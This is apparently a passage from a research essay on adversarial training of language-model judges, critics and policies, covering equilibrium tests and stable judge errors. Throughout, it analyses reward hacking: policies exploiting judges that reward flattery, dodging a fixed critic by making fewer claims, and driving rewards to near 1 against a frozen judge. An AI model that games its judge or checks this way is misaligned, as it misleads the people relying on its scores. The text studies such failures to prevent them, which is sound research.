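Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, used a discriminator as the only reward and matched training with a checking program. This judge is a separate model that reads one answer and, without reasoning first, gives the probability that it is a reference answer. They tested it on multiplication, Countdown-Code and a chemistry task, using the checking programs only to measure accuracy.

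These results qualify two conclusions from RARO. First, a judge that reads one answer at a time doesn't have to produce random rewards, because the policy's reward here is the judge's probability rather than a sampled verdict. Against a perfect imitator, that probability is 50% for every answer, so the reward is as steady as it would be with a tie. Second, a judge can be useful without reasoning, at least on tasks with short, exact answers.

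Bou and colleagues also disagree with Ye and colleagues about the size of the judge. In GAD, replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered a 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Bou and colleagues found that stronger judges gave better rewards. On Countdown-Code, their policy trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge surpassed both baselines that used the checking program after 4,000 steps. One possible reason is that they skip most judge updates while the judge's accuracy is above a threshold, which keeps a strong judge from separating the sources so well that all the policy's answers score near zero. They also trained longer than the baselines, so the comparison shows how well the game can perform but not that it is equally efficient.

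In their last experiment, they trained a policy to write abstracts of grant proposals from titles, and added replay and a slowly changing judge. One copy of the judge trains, and a second copy supplies the rewards, using a running average of the first copy's weights. The policy therefore trains against something like the judge's average past play, which it does not do in RARO. Human scientists and a group of language models found the resulting abstracts harder to tell from real ones than abstracts written by leading general-purpose models.

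### Testing for an equilibrium

These runs show that joint training can improve a policy for hundreds or thousands of steps, and that continuing to train the judge can prevent failures that occur with a frozen one. They do not show that training converges. A benchmark score can rise while the policy and judge cycle without settling, and rewards can hold steady because the critic has defaulted to declaring ties. Discriminator accuracy near 50% is also ambiguous, as noted earlier.

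The rewards can even be the same at an equilibrium and far from one. In a game with score xy and quadratic penalties of strength 0.5 on both players, the score is 0 both at the equilibrium and at x = 1, y = 0. At the latter point, the policy could gain 1 by moving to its best response, y = 2, and the judge could gain 0.25 by moving to x = 0. These gains add up to a duality gap of 1.25, whereas the gap at the equilibrium is 0.

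*A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) proposed tracking the duality gap in adversarial networks, whose loss curves oscillate and do not show when to stop training. The gap is never negative and is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, as *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) points out, but a developer can estimate it by training each player against a frozen copy of the other.

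For a language model, one half of the test is to freeze the policy and train a new judge on its answers and the gold answers. The judge's gain is the current judge's loss on held-out prompts minus the new judge's. The new judge should start from a pretrained model, because further training might never change a critic that always declares ties. The other half is to freeze the current judge, keep training the policy with the same KL penalty, and measure how much its penalized score rises. In RARO, one model plays both roles, so the test requires separate copies to change one player without the other.

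Both searches can miss the best response, so the estimated gains are lower bounds, apart from sampling error. A large gain rules out a Nash equilibrium, but a small one is weak evidence for an equilibrium unless the search was thorough. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) warns that vanishing gradients can hinder the estimate, in which case a player seems to have nothing to gain only because its training has stalled.

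Cai and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues do not report this test for their final models. The GAD experiment with a frozen discriminator comes closest, but that discriminator had trained on answers the student gave before the game began. To measure how much the student could still gain, one could freeze the discriminator from the end of the run and keep training the student, as Farnia and Ozdaglar did with image generators.

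A policy that leads a Stackelberg game may be able to gain against a frozen judge even at the equilibrium, so it needs a different test. The developer should change the policy and retrain the judge on the new answers before comparing the policy's score with its earlier one.

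## Whether the judge at equilibrium is right

A policy and judge that pass these tests are at or near an equilibrium, but the judge can still be wrong. At an equilibrium, the judge cannot do better on its own training signal. If that signal never penalizes an error, training leaves the error in place, and the policy can keep exploiting it.

### How an error can be stable

Suppose the policy can write a plain answer, truly worth 2 points, or a flattering one, worth 1. People label every answer the policy writes, and the judge minimizes its squared error on those labels. The labelers score plain answers correctly, but they enjoy flattery and give it 3 points. If the policy writes flattering answers and the judge scores them at 3, the judge's loss is zero. Switching to plain answers would lower the policy's score from 3 to 2, so neither player gains by changing. Occasionally trying a plain answer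 doesn't help, because the judge would learn to score it at 2, which is still less than 3.

The judge can also be wrong when the labels are accurate. Suppose it correctly scores flattering answers at 1 but scores plain answers, which are worth 2, at 0. The policy writes only flattering answers, so the judge never trains on a plain one and its loss is again zero. Game theorists call a similar situation a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players are wrong only about moves that nobody makes. This error is easier to remove. With a KL penalty of strength 1 and a reference policy that writes both answers equally often, the policy still writes plain answers 27% of the time. The judge then learns their correct score, and the policy comes to favor them.

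Exploration can therefore supply missing labels but cannot correct wrong ones. Two populations could give identical labels even though flattery harms people in only one of them. Every payoff in the game would be the same for both, so training would produce the same judge, which would be wrong for at least one of them. This holds for any order of play and any training algorithm.

Prover-verifier games lead to an accurate verifier because the verifier's loss depends on the correct answer to each question. If the labels instead recorded a popular misconception, the same theorems would give a verifier that is complete and sound with respect to that misconception. Even with correct labels, the proof in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* allows the solver to be wrong at equilibrium. The verifier then makes no mistakes on the solutions it receives, but it may misclassify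 others.

The extreme case is a policy that acts as its own judge. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, analyze this method for a single question, treating all wrong answers as one. Let p be the probability of a correct answer. With three answers per group, their formula makes p change at a rate proportional to

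p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1).

The rate is negative whenever p is below one half, so a model that starts out right 60% of the time ends up always right, while one that starts at 40% ends up always wrong. Once all its answers agree, the reward can no longer change it. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports this happening in practice. The accuracy of majority-vote labels rose briefly, then fell to almost zero as the model settled on consistent but incorrect answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration that treats all answers alike cannot correct a wrong majority, because it preserves the order of the answers' probabilities.

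Yang and colleagues have two models reward each other's answers instead. If both models learn at the same rate, the paper's equations imply that both become always right when their starting probabilities of being right add up to more than one. A model that starts at 40% therefore becomes always right with a partner at 80%. If the partner starts at 55%, both become always wrong, even though the partner would have become always right by itself. A second model is a useful source of labels only if it is right where the first is wrong.

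### A checker that rules on one criterion

*RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, takes its labels from an external checker. Suppose an answer y to a prompt x has to meet every criterion in a set C(x), and let R(x, y, c) be 1 if it meets criterion c and 0 if it does not. The goal is to write answers that meet all of them:

max over π: E[product over c in C(x) of R(x, y, c)].

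A product of zeros and ones is 1 only if every factor is 1, which is also when their minimum is 1. The goal is therefore the same as

max over π: E[min over c in C(x) of R(x, y, c)].

Finding this minimum by checking every criterion is expensive for a long text and impossible for a program with endless possible inputs. RLAC instead trains a critic, a language model that reads the answer and names one criterion that it probably fails. The average of R over the critic's proposals is never below the minimum, and it equals the minimum if the critic names a failed criterion whenever one exists. This gives the min-max problem

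max over π, min over critics: E[R(x, y, c)], where the critic chooses c.

A validator, which stays fixed during training, decides whether the answer meets the proposed criterion. If the answer fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed.

One test used short biographies, in which each factual claim is a criterion. The validator first confirms that the claim appears in the sentence the critic pointed to, so the critic cannot win by inventing a mistake. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia. The test measured success by FactScore, the share of a biography's claims that Wikipedia supports. For eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, RLAC reached 0.889 with about 77,000 checks, while a method that checks every claim reached 0.867 with 439,000. The test covered only 50 people, but RLAC also led in the three other combinations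 of model and length. However, the validator was part of FactScore, so this comparison cannot reveal the validator's errors.

Further runs with a 4-billion-parameter model separate the contributions of the critic and the validator. The counts are averages per biography.

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
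| Fixed critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

With random verdicts, the policy ended up slightly worse than before training, so the contest between policy and critic did not produce accuracy by itself. The fixed critic led to the highest FactScore, but the policy achieved it by making fewer claims. The objective permits this because every criterion concerns a claim in the text, so omitting a claim can't violate any criterion. The policy also learned to avoid the fixed critic's habits. The share of the fixed critic's suspicions that were unfounded quickly rose to about 81%, compared with about 60% for the trained critic by round 16.

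The pattern was similar for code, where the critic proposes a test case that the program might fail. Over three rounds, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Training the critic had little effect on the programs. On HumanEval, the policy solved two more of the 164 programming problems with the trained critic (93.3%) than with the fixed one (92.1%).

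The validator's errors affect the equilibrium in two ways. If the validator approves a false claim, the critic earns nothing by naming it, so the policy can keep making it. If the validator rejects something correct, the critic has an incentive to find that case. For code, the validator compares the policy's program with a solution written by another 7-billion-parameter model, which developers kept only if it did almost perfectly on existing tests. Suppose such a solution gives the wrong output on 0.3% of inputs, with errors independent across inputs, and the critic can choose among 500 inputs. A check on one random input would fail a correct program 0.3% of the time, but a perfect critic could find an input that fails it 78% of the time. A validator therefore has to be more reliable in a game than in random spot checks.

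### Rules that seldom accept a wrong answer

A judge can also learn from a rule that recognizes only some correct answers, as long as the rule rarely accepts wrong ones. *COOPER* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that extracts the final answer from a math solution and compares it with a reference answer. In a test on 1,098 solutions, the program accepted 360, of which 345 were correct (96% precision). But it recognized only 63% of the correct solutions, because it could not parse many of the others.

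The Cooper method trains the policy on the scores of a learned judge that reads the question, the reference answer and the solution. After each policy update, the judge trains on new pairs. The winner of each pair is one of the policy's solutions that the program accepted, and the loser is the same solution after another language model has rewritten it to reach a wrong answer. The rewritten version enters the training data only if the program rejects it.

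| Reward for the policy | Average accuracy on five math benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.93% |
| Fixed judge | 38.91% |
| Program alone | 57.48% |
| Judge retrained with Cooper | 58.02% |

The fixed judge started with an accuracy of 89.42% on the same kind of test, but after about 120 steps of training against it, rewards jumped to nearly 1 and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Under Cooper, which retrains the judge alongside the policy, rewards stayed around 0.5 and the judge's accuracy stayed near 89.7%. The rule-based program alone did almost as well as Cooper, so the experiment is stronger evidence that retraining the judge prevents a collapse than that a learned judge improves on the program.

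The judge's training pairs also never include the policy's own wrong solutions as losers, because every loser is a rewritten version of a correct solution. If the policy finds a kind of wrong solution that the judge overrates, retraining corrects the judge only if that kind resembles the rewritten ones. A wrong solution that the program accepts can enter the data as a winner. The 96% precision applies to a fixed set of solutions and could fall if the policy learned to write more wrong solutions that pass. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on checking tools that many domains lack.

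### Disagreement as a sign of error

Without a checker, a developer can assume that an answer is bad if one reward model rates it highly and another rates it poorly. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* uses this assumption in a method called Adv-RM. The developer trains a language model by reinforcement learning to find such answers, then pairs each one with an ordinary answer and labels the ordinary answer as better. The developer then trains a new reward model on the original comparisons plus about 1,000 of these pairs.

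The assumption is reasonable only when the disagreement is large. In a test that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative one among the answers found by the search (−0.70). When the search targeted three leading reward models, human annotators judged the answer it found worse than an ordinary one in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model. So some of the added labels are probably wrong.

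After two rounds of search and retraining, the search no longer succeeded. Policies could then train for up to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. The best quality they reached improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that developers had more time to stop training. The whole procedure used about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

Exploits may remain even when the search fails, because it can find only answers on which the two reward models disagree. If both overrate an answer, the search never adds it to the training data, as the paper acknowledges. In the experiments with a known ground truth, the two models trained on the same data in a different order, so they probably shared any errors that came from the data. Suppose each model overrates 5% of the kinds of bad answers a policy could write. If their errors are independent, both overrate only 0.25%,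 and the search can in principle find the rest. If they share four fifths of their errors, both overrate 4%, and the search cannot find those however many rounds it runs. The search is also a training run that can get stuck, like the searches for a best response in the duality-gap test. A longer run or a stronger model might find an exploit that it missed.

### Labels from the training process itself

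Two systems from 2026 train their judges without human labels or answer keys during the game. Their training relies instead on an assumption about which answer is better, based on how the models produced each one.

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses one 8-billion-parameter model to write both answers and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer to a particular question. A frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model scores the answers against the rubric, and the policy trains on these scores. The rubric writer's reward increases with the margin by which the frozen model scores a preferred answer above a rejected one. In the main type of pair, the preferred answer comes from the current policy and the rejected one from an earlier stage of training.

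On RewardBench 2, which mostly asks a judge to pick the best of four answers, the frozen model's accuracy was 26.2% with rubrics from the untrained writer, about the level of guessing. Rubrics from the trained writer raised it to 46.0%. A fixed reward model scored 86.4% but produced a worse policy, which averaged 59.7% across 12 benchmarks compared with 69.3% for EvoLM. As with the reasoning judges described earlier, accuracy on a fixed set of answers did not predict how well a judge withstood optimization. The comparison is weaker evidence for retraining the rubric writer, since the untrained writer's rubrics already produced a policy that averaged 67.5%.

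The assumption that later answers are better holds only while training improves the policy, which is what the judge is supposed to ensure. Suppose later answers are better than earlier ones in 60% of pairs but longer in 90%. A rubric that perfectly identifies quality agrees with 60% of the labels, while one that rewards length agrees with 90%. The rubric writer therefore learns to reward length, the policy writes longer answers, and the next set of labels again agrees with the rubric. Only the frozen model's tendency not to apply a bad rubric, or the weak KL penalty, counteracts this drift.

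The rubrics also became more specific during training. The share of criteria containing an expected value, such as the answer to a math problem, rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. Having an expected value makes the small model's task easier, but the same network writes the rubric and the answer. If it makes the same mistake in both, the wrong answer gets a high score, as under majority voting. Some evidence suggests that the rubrics reflect more than the model's own habits. On health questions that were not part of training, rankings based on the trained writer's rubrics agreed with rankings based on expert rubrics 58.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the untrained writer's rubrics.

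*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a challenger model to write difficult tasks, a solver model to answer them, and a judge model to score the answers. Half of the judge's training pairs rank the solver's answer above the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver is trained to answer well. The other half rank an answer assembled from solutions to subtasks above the solver's direct answer.

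To test these labels, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. In the first round, Opus agreed with 87.9% of the solver-challenger labels and 21.1% of the subtask labels, or about 55% of the judge's labels overall. Agreement on the solver-challenger labels later fell to about 66%, as the tasks became too hard for both models. Agreement on the subtask labels stayed below half for three rounds and later reached 70% to 80%.

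The judge still improved on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, where its accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95% over ten rounds. On the hardest pairs, in which the better answer has the plainer style, its accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85%. The solver's average score across all benchmarks reached 37.59, compared with 34.54 when the judge stayed frozen. The two solvers scored similarly for three rounds, and then the one with the frozen judge stopped improving.

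J-Zero does have an outside signal, but it comes before the game. Its judge starts as a ready-made reward model that already reflects a large set of preference data, and each round updates it only eight times. This reward model is from the same family as the fixed one that did badly in the EvoLM comparison. One possible reason J-Zero's judge did better, even when frozen, is that the solver trained for only 150 steps, compared with 500 in EvoLM.

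The solver-challenger labels have a weakness similar to that of EvoLM's labels. The solver is trained to raise the judge's score, so if it learns to flatter, the label still ranks its answer above the challenger's plainer one. The judge then learns to reward flattery more, and no label of this type penalizes it. The subtask labels could counteract this error only if assembling an answer from parts removed the flattery.

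### What a value judge could use

No program can check whether people would approve of an answer after informed reflection, but a value judge could use weaker versions of most of these signals.

| Signal | Version for a value judge | Errors it could leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| External checker | People rule on one specific objection to an answer | Objections that the critic never raises or that people misjudge |
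| High-precision rule | Clear cases on which almost everyone agrees after reflection | Errors on contested questions |
| Disagreement between judges | Judges fitted to different people's comparisons | Errors that all the judges share |
| Later answers over earlier ones | Any policy in training | Any trend that training itself introduced |
| Assembled answers over direct ones | Answers revised after hearing objections | Rationalizations that resemble reflection |
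| Gold answers | Answers from people whose judgment others trust | The experts' own errors |

Disagreement is harder to interpret here than in Adv-RM. Two judges may rate an answer differently because the people whose comparisons they were trained on disagree even after reflection. In that case, treating every disputed answer as bad would train the policy to avoid contested positions, including ones that most people would come to accept. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is good either, since judges can share a prejudice that reflection would remove.

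Ranking revised answers above first drafts comes closest to the definition of a value judge, because the revision stands in for reflection. But in the first round of J-Zero, the more elaborate process gave the worse answer about four times in five. It began winning most comparisons only in the fourth round, once the solver was better at the subtasks. So a developer would need people to check whether revision improves answers to value questions before using revision as a label.

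People can also act as the validator in a game like RLAC's. A critic would name the most serious objection to an answer, and a panel would hear both sides and decide whether the objection holds. At ten minutes per check, a run with 77,000 checks would take each panel member about 12,800 hours, so the panel could label only a small share of the answers and the judge would have to generalize from them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives some reason to think that a few labels can help. True labels for selected problems greatly reduced the collapse of models trained on their own majority votes. But those were math and logic problems, for which a true label is exact.

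The game can make such labels more useful by finding the answers the judge is most likely to get wrong. If the judge errs on 2% of the policy's answers, 1,000 panel verdicts on random answers reveal about 20 errors. If 40% of a critic's flags are correct, close to the rate of RLAC's trained critic on code, 1,000 verdicts on flagged answers reveal about 400. Retraining the judge on these verdicts would also keep it current as the policy changes.

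The game cannot make the panel's verdicts sound. If panel members decide in haste, or if a fluent critic persuades them of bad objections, the judge and the policy will adapt to those verdicts as readily as to good ones, and the players' scores would not show the difference. The same problem arises with a frozen judge, where the equilibrium is only as good as the judge's predictions.

A developer therefore needs some reflective verdicts that neither player trains on. These verdicts have to cover random answers from the final policy, because answers selected by the critic would make the judge look less accurate than it is. With 400 such verdicts, the developer could estimate the judge's accuracy on that policy to within about five percentage points. Further training would change the policy's answers, so the developer would need a new sample.
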